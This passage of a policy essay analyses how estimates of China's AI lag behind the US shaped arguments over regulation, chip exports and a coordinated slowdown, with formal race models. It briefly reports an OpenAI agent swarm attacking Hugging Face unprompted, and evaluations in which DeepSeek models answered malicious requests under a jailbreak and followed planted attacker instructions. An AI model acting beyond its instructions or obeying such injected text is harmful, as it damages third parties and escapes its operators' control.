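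The obvious target was Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios. Sacks told Axios that the danger lay in "bureaucratic controls" driven by hysteria, fear and companies seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic could gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive, and Sacks invests in AI companies, which could gain from fewer rules.

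The approval system he described can't have caused K3, because it was still only a proposal. Trump had revoked Biden's order eighteen months before K3 came out, and in June 2026 he had set up a voluntary framework for sharing advanced models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that China was closing the gap but denied that American regulation was the reason (Marcus, *An open letter to David Sacks*). The timing supports him, at least for federal rules.

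Since August 2023, China has required companies to register many public AI services with the government and pass a security assessment. The assessments mostly cover political content, so they can't replace tests of hacking ability. But China's experience shows that a country can require checks before release while its companies stay within months of the frontier.

Other commentators drew different lessons from the same release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, and that Marcus questioned why American companies were spending about $1 trillion on AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed distillation and said sanctions were "on the table". Thorbecke concluded in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that America needed better open models. A shorter lag is compatible with all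 of these explanations and provides little evidence for any one of them.

Several writers replied that there was no reason to panic, because K3 was not at the frontier. Moonshot itself had said that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* summarises an opinion piece that judged K3 good but below frontier level, and probably without dangerous hacking abilities. thezvi wrote that commentators repeatedly announce the end of America's lead when a Chinese model does well on one impressive benchmark, and that this reasoning had convinced people in Washington several times and affected policy.

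Even Ryan Fedasiuk, who had put the gap at a matter of weeks, told the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on" (Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

The tests published the following week supported the sceptics on hacking, but the sceptics' reply disputes only the size of the lead, so it would fail against a Chinese model that matched the best American one. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* made an argument that holds whether K3 was one month behind or six. It found K3 disappointing, but warned that hackers could strip the safeguards from later and stronger open models. It argued that a ban would be futile and that governments should start preparing.

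### A comfortable lead and the same conclusion

Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the lead to praise the administration's approach. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, he credited Trump's AI Action Plan for the evaluation. He said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's security tests partly supported his warning. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. But neither result measures how far DeepSeek was behind the American models in ability.

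The same evaluation also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. If the race is about having the largest ecosystem, as the White House had written two months earlier, that growth matters at least as much as DeepSeek's lower test scores.

In January 2026 Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that America was leading China "by a lot". PolitiFact checked the claim and found experts who put the lead at only months. It also cited the previous June's estimate from Sacks, Trump's own adviser, who had described the lead in very different terms.

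Lutnick took up the theme again after K3, posting that CAISI's report showed the model was behind America's leading ones and crediting the country's innovators. The report, by UK AISI and CAISI, was preliminary and covered only hacking, so it did not prove a general lead. The Decoder notes that CAISI's chart of hacking ability since early 2025 shows both countries improving, with China consistently behind.

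According to Marcus, Sacks responded to Lutnick's post by promoting American primacy and minimal regulation. If that is a fair summary, Sacks argued for the same policy twice within about a week, once on the grounds that the US lead might disappear and once when the government had just confirmed it.

In September 2026, as leading AI executives urged caution, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. The Associated Press (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*) and CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*) reported the remarks. His position does not depend on a particular estimate of the lead, since a narrow lead would make slowing down look dangerous and a wide one would make it look unnecessary.

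People who say that light regulation produced the lead have to show that the lead would have been smaller with more rules, and the record since 2023 doesn't show this. Every model at the top of the ECI was American both while Biden's order was in force and after Trump revoked it, and the lag rose and fell under Trump with no obvious connection to regulation. American companies also had more money and far more chips than their Chinese rivals throughout, which probably explains more of the lead than light regulation does.

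### How long would testing take?

Sacks did not say how many weeks of delay the rules he opposed would cause. There also seems to be no published measurement of the delay from mandatory testing, which is unsurprising while the federal scheme is voluntary.

Two assessments give a rough idea of how long the tests take. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its full assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The British and American institutes published their narrower assessment of K3 within a week of K3's announcement. Testing for new dangerous abilities might take longer.

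Fable 5, the first American model to score higher than K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, was 37 days old when Moonshot announced K3. A rule that delayed every American release by more than 37 days would have put K3 first on that index. On the ECI, the delay would have had to exceed 4.4 months. A 22-day test would not have put K3 first on either index, and a six-week review would have done so only on the Artificial Analysis index.

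Some of the testing could also happen while companies are already holding a model back. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, twice as long as CAISI needed to test GLM-5.2.

These comparisons assume that each release is delayed once and that the company keeps working on its next model in the meantime. A rule that slows development itself would shorten the lead more, because the losses add up. If it cut the pace of American progress by a tenth and left the Chinese pace unchanged, a six-month lead would last five years and a three-month lead two and a half.

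Sacks's worry about officials is better founded than his worry about tests. If the Commerce Department did withhold CAISI's R1 results for months, as the former State Department official claimed in Just Security, an approval agency that worked the same way could use up most of a six-month lead. Uncertainty can also cause delay, if scaling01 was right about why American companies were holding back models in July 2026. Both problems are arguments for having no rules, but also for having clear rules with a deadline for the government's decision.

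Bans on data centres, which Sacks listed alongside approval rules, would work differently because they limit computing power. Under the formula for the effect of a chip shortage, with the same assumptions about progress, losing a fifth of American computing power would shorten the lead by about 1.3 months, whatever its initial length. That is more than a three-week test would shorten it, and a company couldn't make up for the loss by testing and developing at the same time. A local ban that moves a data centre to another state would shorten the lead much less.

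### Rules that protect the lead

The racing argument can also support some rules, especially those that protect models from theft. A thief who copied the weights of the best American model would immediately erase the lead in that model's abilities, without needing the chips to train it. Vance promised in Paris to protect American AI from "theft and misuse", so the administration already accepts the goal of preventing theft.

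Whether a narrow lead makes security more urgent depends on why the lead matters. If only its length in months matters, a thief gains less when the lead is narrow. Suppose a security rule delays a release by three weeks, and theft would erase the whole lead. On average, the rule saves more time than it loses if it lowers the chance of theft by more than about 12 percentage points when the lead is six months, or about 23 points when it is three months.

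If the aim is to stay ahead at all, the case for security against theft gets stronger as the lead narrows. A country with a narrow lead has less room for setbacks, and a capable rival could quickly build on what it stole. People who say that every month counts should find this persuasive and be most willing to accept security measures that needn't delay a release, such as limiting which employees can copy a model's weights.

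## How has the lead been used to argue for slowing down or coordinating with China?

Some people argue that if American companies are many months ahead, they can slow down for part of that time, make their models safer and still stay ahead. David Sacks, in contrast, thinks safety rules would waste the lead. There is also an argument for slowing down if the lead is only a few weeks, because neither country could then count on winning and both would be better off slowing down together.

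Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of using a large US lead to slow down. No one equally prominent argues that a small lead is a reason to slow down or coordinate with China, although Chinese state newspapers come close.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, twelve days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety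 work can keep up.

The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask for a slowdown now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so people who disagreed about when one would be needed could sign. They also did not mention China or the size of any lead. They wanted international tools because each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That reason applies whether the lead is one month or ten, so people on both sides of the argument about the lead could sign.

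Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the companies might gain from slowing down but none can risk doing it alone. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Despite this pressure, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, but a company can survive a pause that short much more easily than one lasting a year.

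Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, were more cautious than the letter's signatories. Their *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* breaks the letter into the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good protection. Fist and Khan are unsure how far these claims hold, so they recommend preparations that would have little downside if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

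### Amodei's change of mind

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei still treated the lead as something to secure. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He credited export controls with much of the American lead and asked for stricter ones. He also backed Anthropic's proposal to let the government block unsafe models, but he did not suggest slowing down. The three-year gap in his comparison is more than twice as long as any in Epoch AI's data.

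By 12 September Amodei had changed his mind about speed, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

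Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to stop training models. He thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time.

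Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

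In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. He concluded that the democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's access to data centres abroad. Amodei didn't say how large a lead would be enough, and the people Qian asked in Washington had no clear answer either.

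In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and still wanted to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls.

Dario Amodei's critics point to his interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that held every company in its current place would benefit the leader. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own strategy requires it to stay near the front, which pushes others to go faster. Neither objection settles the quantitative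 question of whether the US lead is long enough to allow a slowdown.

### The argument from a small lead

The state-run China Daily disputed Amodei's account of the gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper wrote that American barriers to chips and distillation had failed, and cited DeepSeek and Kimi K3 as proof. It called Amodei's plan a response to Chinese competition and said the two countries should cooperate on risks neither can manage alone. The article also reports that Chinese standards officials have themselves warned that AI could develop beyond human control.

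The Global Times, another state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The Global Times argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Both newspapers write for a government that wants the chip controls lifted, and a small US lead helps its case. China Daily's position is also a little awkward, because Beijing would have little reason to object to the barriers if they had really failed.

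An invented example shows why the size of the lead matters to this argument. Suppose each country values winning at 1 and both losing and a disaster at 0. An all-out race ends in disaster 20 per cent of the time, and a joint slowdown 5 per cent of the time. If the slowdown gives each country an even chance of winning, it is worth 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, to each. A race between equals is worth only 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so both should prefer the slowdown. But if the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning the race, racing is worth 0.72 to the United States and 0.08 to China, and only China would prefer this slowdown.

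But if the joint slowdown instead preserved the American lead, so that the United States still had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would be worth 0.855 to the Americans and 0.095 to the Chinese, more than the race is worth to either. The case for coordination therefore does not depend on the lead being small. The size of the lead mainly affects what terms the leader would accept, and a Chinese government that thinks it is about to catch up has little reason to agree to terms that keep it behind.

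Many supporters of a joint slowdown argue that a country slowing down alone would lose its place. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and cites the campaign group PauseAI as an example.

### How long a lead lasts

One can measure capability in months of normal American progress. Suppose the United States runs at a fraction s of its normal pace, while China keeps the pace the Americans had. Each month the Americans advance by s and the Chinese by 1, so the gap closes by 1 − s. A lag of L months therefore lasts for

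L / (1 − s) months

At half speed, s is 0.5 and the lead lasts twice as long as the lag. But China may be unable to keep up its pace if the Americans slow down, because some of its progress comes from copying them. If a share d of Chinese progress depends on copying the American frontier, that share slows down along with the Americans. The Chinese pace falls to 1 − d(1 − s), the gap closes by only (1 − d)(1 − s) a month, and the lead lasts for

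L / ((1 − d)(1 − s)) months

| Lag (L) | Where the figure comes from | Half speed, no copying | Half speed, half of Chinese progress copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 5 months | Kimi K3 on the ECI, July 2026 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 8 months | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, May 2026 | 16 months | 32 months |

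The choice of index thus changes how long American companies could slow down before losing their lead by more than a factor of five. These durations overstate the resulting delay, because the companies keep advancing during the slowdown. After sixteen months at half speed, they would be only eight months behind where they would otherwise have been. Without copying, the delay always equals L, whether they slow down a little for a long time or a lot for a short time.

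Amodei wants an extra year or two, but most estimates put the US lead in late 2026 at six to seven months. The rest of the time would have to come from a wider lead, a Chinese slowdown or a large share of Chinese progress depending on copying. If L is the lead and d is the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying, the possible delay is L / (1 − d). A lead of 6.5 months would then allow a delay of one year if d is about 0.46 and two years if d is about 0.73.

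Nobody has measured d, but differences in computing power allow a guess. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Because researchers can't split all their work into parallel experiments, he thinks this makes research only about 1.9 times faster when the two have equally good AI. If Chinese companies match the American pace only by following American ones, on their own they would move at 1/1.9 of that pace, which makes d about 0.47 (1 − 1/1.9). A lead of 6.5 months would then allow a delay of about twelve months.

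That is the bottom of Amodei's range, and the calculation is optimistic. Chinese companies may keep pace partly because they use their chips better, which would continue if the Americans slowed down. They also probably haven't absorbed everything that American companies have shown to work. On the other hand, ChinaTalk estimates a sixteenfold difference in computing power, not 3.5-fold, which would imply a larger d.

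Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead far less than the slowdown Amodei now proposes. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of such rules at 1 to 2 per cent, against a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing power. If they slowed progress by 2 per cent, they would take 27 years to use up a lead of 6.5 months. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against Amodei's slowdown than against rules on testing and disclosure.

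### A full pause and other complications

In a full pause (s = 0), American models stop improving. The pause can last until a Chinese model reaches their level, and that length of time is by definition the forward-looking gap. It equals the lag only if Chinese developers make the same progress as quickly as American developers did.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 lagged by about five months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but the analyst scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Claude Mythos Preview only around March 2027. On that forecast, the US could have paused at the level of Mythos for seven to eight months before a Chinese model caught up, or five to eleven months across scaling01's uncertainty range. The forecast does not account for the fact that a pause would have left Chinese developers with no new American models to copy.

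The calculations above assume that Chinese models improve as fast as American ones normally do, which is about right according to the ECI. By Mozilla's figures, open models improve 1.4 times as fast as closed ones and are 4.4 months behind. If the same were true of China and the United States, the lead would last under five months with American development at half speed and about three months during a full American pause.

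They also assume that nobody steals a model and that companies have no stronger unreleased ones. A theft would end the lead at once. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models. That would turn a lead of 6.5 months into 8.5, which would last seventeen months if American companies developed at half speed.

The lag is a poor measure of how much of the lead a slowdown has used up. Suppose the lag is eight months when American companies halve their speed. For the next eight months, new Chinese models reach levels that American models passed before the slowdown, so the measured lag stays at eight months. It then falls by one month each month, reaching zero in month sixteen. A government watching only the lag would see no change until half its time was gone. The gap in scores would start to shrink immediately.

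If both countries agreed to halve their speed, the lag would grow from eight months to sixteen, because each step would take twice as long. Anyone who did not know about the agreement would probably report that China was falling further behind.

### Racing to the precipice

In 2013 Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published *Racing to the precipice*, a formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of how a race affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − q wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability q and causes a disaster otherwise.

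A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The equilibrium is the set of choices in which no team would gain if it alone changed its choice.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, one can work out the equilibrium in a few lines. Let the leader be ahead by D and choose safety q. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just under q − D, which gives it a payoff of about q − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets q(1 − e). It prefers to cut corners whenever q × e is greater than D, so the safest level the leader can choose without losing its place is

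q = D / e

up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.25 can afford a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75 per cent chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 0.5 can reduce that to 50 per cent. Amodei's view that a larger lead leaves more room for caution follows directly from this result, as does the worry that a close race makes everyone careless.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and more enmity tend to increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, c, its safety level in equilibrium is c / (1 + (n − 1)e), where n is the number of teams and e is the level of enmity. At full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. This is a reason to worry about a race with several strong companies in each country.

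The most surprising conclusion was that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. The percentages below are the chances of disaster with two teams, calculated from the model's rules and assuming that the leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing its lead.

| What the teams know | Full enmity, μ = 1 | Full enmity, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
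|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the danger is lowest when the teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks. But the American and Chinese governments already know roughly how good their own models are, so their choice is between knowing only their own capability and knowing their rival's too. Learning the rival's capability increases the danger in the middle column, reduces it in the right-hand column and doesn't change it in the left-hand column.

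In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that information about rivals can lower the risk as well as raise it. The 2013 result is therefore a weak argument for keeping estimates of the lag secret. It better supports caution about announcing that China has caught up, since belief in a tie pushes both sides to cut corners, whether or not the belief is true.

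The model is very simple, since teams choose their safety level once and can't negotiate or copy a rival. A recent preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute allows for a pause. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, it describes a two-player race whose outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the chance that there is no prize. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower speeds up to overtake it.

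The New Indian Express reads Amodei's essay as a response to the last case, with export controls meant to stop the sprint. According to its account of the preprint, the sprint ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Evidence about accidents would then be more useful than chip controls, yet Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. Counting paragraphs is a crude test, and nobody knows how much the Chinese leadership fears losing control of AI. But Amodei could easily add more sharing of incident data to his plan, as the criticism suggests.

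The preprint also implies that talk of a decisive victory makes agreement harder, because a larger prize gives each side more reason to race. Trump told reporters on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times.

### Can anyone check that the other side is slowing down?

A joint slowdown needs some way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's proposals with arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because countries could not then reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Amodei cites the SALT agreements between the US and the Soviet Union as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much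 like one answering customers' questions.

The objection is strong against a general speed limit but weaker against other agreements. Amodei describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and governments could begin at the lower levels without measuring anyone's pace. Inside the United States, the embedded evaluators he proposes could observe training runs that satellites can't detect, but extending the idea to China would require each government to admit evaluators the other trusts.

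The researcher Nathan Lambert raises a related difficulty in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, which is that nobody can measure the frontier. In the same week, one index put Kimi K3 one and a half months behind and another put it five months behind, so both sides would have to agree on an index before a treaty could cap progress by a score. Parrack instead defines pacing as a cap on something such as the computing power that companies use for research. That is easier to define but still hard to inspect, because the same chips can do research one day and serve customers the next. Parrack's estimate of how research speeds up with more chips implies that halving this computing power would slow research to about 70 per cent of its former pace.

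A larger lead also lets the United States accept weaker inspections under an agreement to slow down, because it has more time to detect cheating. If both countries agree to run at half speed and China secretly keeps its normal pace, China gains half a month every month. The United States then has L / (1 − s) months to notice before China draws level, where L is the lead in months and s is the agreed speed as a fraction of the normal pace. That is three months if the lead is 1.5 months, and sixteen if it is eight.

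China would have no lead to protect it if American companies cheated on a joint slowdown. It would fall further behind every month, and the strongest American models would be the hardest to examine because they are unreleased. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, so outsiders can at least test those. A small US lead would make a joint slowdown more attractive to Washington but leave it much less time to discover that the slowdown had failed.

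### Does widening the lead first provoke the race?

Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The Global Times read this as an attempt to hold China back, and the position has critics in America too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also asks how long a country must lead, by how much and on which capabilities, for its lead to be decisive.

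In the 2013 model, safety depends on the lead divided by enmity (D / e). If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level the leader could maintain would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. Controls therefore improve safety in the model only if they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity.

It is hard to say which effect is larger. China's drive to build its own chips began years before the controls, so the controls can't have started the race. The dispute over Amodei's essay also didn't stop the two governments from announcing an AI dialogue later in September. But Beijing may be less willing to accept inspections or limits if it thinks Washington wants permanent superiority. Amodei can reply that without controls, China could rush to catch up as soon as the US slowed down, and he would have a point as long as no agreement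 prevents that.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, questions Anthropic's assumption that the contest will be decided within the next two years. In January 2025 Amodei expected the decisive period to be 2026 or 2027, and in May 2026 his company described it as 2028. If the decisive period keeps moving, a country that plans to widen its lead now and slow down later may never slow down. The September essay and the pause in OpenAI's training show that companies can change course, but Amodei still wants the lead to be as large as possible, and that goal has no end point.

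### When AI speeds up research

The value of a month of lead changes if AI takes over much of the work of building AI. Suppose this triples the American pace while China continues at the old one. American companies could then run at a third of their new speed and use the rest of their computing power for safety work, and under the formula their lead would never run out.

Parrack argues for pacing because, he says, the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research. He argues that computing power increasingly turns into research speed as AI does more of the research. In his view, the United States could use some of its lead to work on safety and security, then match China's research pace with a fraction of its own chips.

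He adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many copies. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount once, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or seventeen times as much. The ratio would be only slightly lower if several American companies each matched it separately.

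Parrack's argument weakens the case for protecting every month of the model lead, and it supports slowing down better than Amodei's focus on the lag does. But it depends on the chip controls holding, and Parrack lists their possible failure as an objection. It also assumes that China couldn't catch up by pooling its companies' chips, while American companies keep theirs separate. His estimate of how much computing power speeds up AI development is uncertain too, since the Chinese lag has stayed roughly stable for three years while the gap in computing power grew.

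Acceleration can also make a lead run out faster. Suppose American companies reach the point at which AI could triple their pace, but a speed limit holds them to the old one. China reaches the same point L months later and triples its pace. The Americans are then L months ahead, measured at the old pace, and China gains two of those months every month, so it catches up after another L/2 months. The speed limit can therefore last 1.5 × L months before the lead is gone, or nine months if the lead is six. To get Amodei's extra year or two this way, American companies would need a lead of eight to sixteen months when they reached the point at which AI could triple their pace.

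Theft could end the restraint sooner. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy research secrets, and says that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state. He lists more time to improve security as a benefit of slowing down. But a model that could triple the speed of research would be the one most worth stealing, so companies would need that security before they reached the threshold and stopped.

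## Did the revised estimates change policy, or only its justification?

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government revoked AI rules, restricted one Nvidia chip and then relented, allowed sales of a stronger one, threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, and agreed to regular talks with Beijing. People cited China's lag in nearly all the debates about these decisions. But it is hard to find a decision that an estimate caused. Only Kimi K3 clearly seems to have changed what officials did and when.

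### Four conditions

An estimate probably moved a decision if the decision meets these conditions:

- It came after the revision of the estimate.
- It went in the direction the revision implied.
- It was not already under way.
- The people who took it defended it with that figure.

People draw opposite conclusions about chip policy from the same lag, so only the officials' own arguments can show which policy they took an estimate to support. The condition that officials cite the estimate when defending the decision can mislead, because they may quote a figure that had no effect on them or act on one they keep secret, such as CAISI's unpublished first results on R1. The clearest evidence against influence is that the decision was already under way when the estimate appeared, because the estimate can't have started it.

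| Estimate and decision | After the revision? | In the implied direction? | New? | Defended with the figure? | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and the deregulation of 2025 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Campaign promise, lobbying |
| DeepSeek-R1 and the H20 licence rule | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | Fear of military use, then trade talks |
| Estimates of late 2025 and H200 sales | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | Trade, revenue, Nvidia's lobbying |
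| Kimi K3 and measures against Chinese models | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Older complaints about distillation, the Nvidia scandal |
| Estimates of 2026 and the US–China AI dialogue | Partly | No | No | No | Summit diplomacy, the attack on Hugging Face |

None of the five meets all four conditions.

### Deregulation after R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day that Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order. The July 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal. On 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell, Trump ordered his staff to write what became the AI Action Plan. The shock over R1 can't have caused either decision.

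Companies had also been warning about China for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies like facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Samm Sacks, a China specialist, described the method to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This kind of lobbying requires a Chinese threat, but it doesn't depend on any particular estimate of how far China is behind. The article is better evidence that the argument was old than that it worked, because it is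 easier to document what companies said than what persuaded officials.

R1 may still have affected the Action Plan's content. The plan supports American open-weight models and orders CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and both measures look like responses to DeepSeek. If so, one effect of R1 was more official estimates of the US lead.

### The H20 and the H200

The Commerce Department was already tightening chip controls when R1 came out. A rule in the Federal Register (2025), dated 16 January, strengthened the checks that chip factories make on new customers. The department justified the rule by arguing that China wanted advanced chips and AI to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, a reason that applies regardless of the size of the US lead.

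R1 could have influenced the administration's April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20, because Amodei and others had cited it in calling for a ban on the chip. But officials did not defend the rule that way. Nvidia said the government's stated concern was that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. David Sacks's estimate of the American lead did not change between January and June, so it can't explain why the administration relented in July. Trade bargaining is a better explanation, since Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the H20 was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

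The H200 decision seems to fit the estimates better, at least in its timing. Trump announced the sales in December 2025, when the lag on the ECI was the longest since R1's release, and a government that thought a long lead made chip sales safe might well have chosen that moment. But Trump stressed in his announcement that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the revenue. The resulting rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of each chip to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. That cap preserves an American advantage in the number of chips, and it would allow the same sales however far behind Chinese models were.

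At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Chinese AI executives named limited computing power and the export controls as major obstacles to catching up, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, who headed Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, and Zhipu's Jie Tang said the gap might be widening. These statements are fairly credible because they give Washington a reason to keep the controls. If the executives were right, the H200 decision loosened controls that were helping to keep the US lead long.

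### Kimi K3

The response to K3 is the best candidate for a policy change driven by a revised estimate. Within about ten days of the model's announcement, Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, as DW reported, and Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face sanctions or a place on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security also opened an investigation into how Chinese companies were getting restricted chips, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

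The complaints predate K3. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had linked 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and the White House made its own accusation in April. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites an Axios report that parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models and that K3 revived the effort. The article quotes Chinese experts criticising the idea.

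Officials justified the threats by citing alleged theft and access to chips, and did not cite a lag in months. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 through an internal platform that switched access methods to avoid detection, and that it had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips. Moonshot denied the distillation charge, telling a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*.

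Kratsios's allegations did not depend on K3's quality, since a company could do everything he alleged and still release a model a year behind the frontier. But K3's quality probably explains the timing of the threats, because Anthropic's February report had not led to similar ones against Moonshot. The campaign continued despite K3's weaker results in the official hacking tests, and the intelligence agencies issued their advisory on distillation in September.

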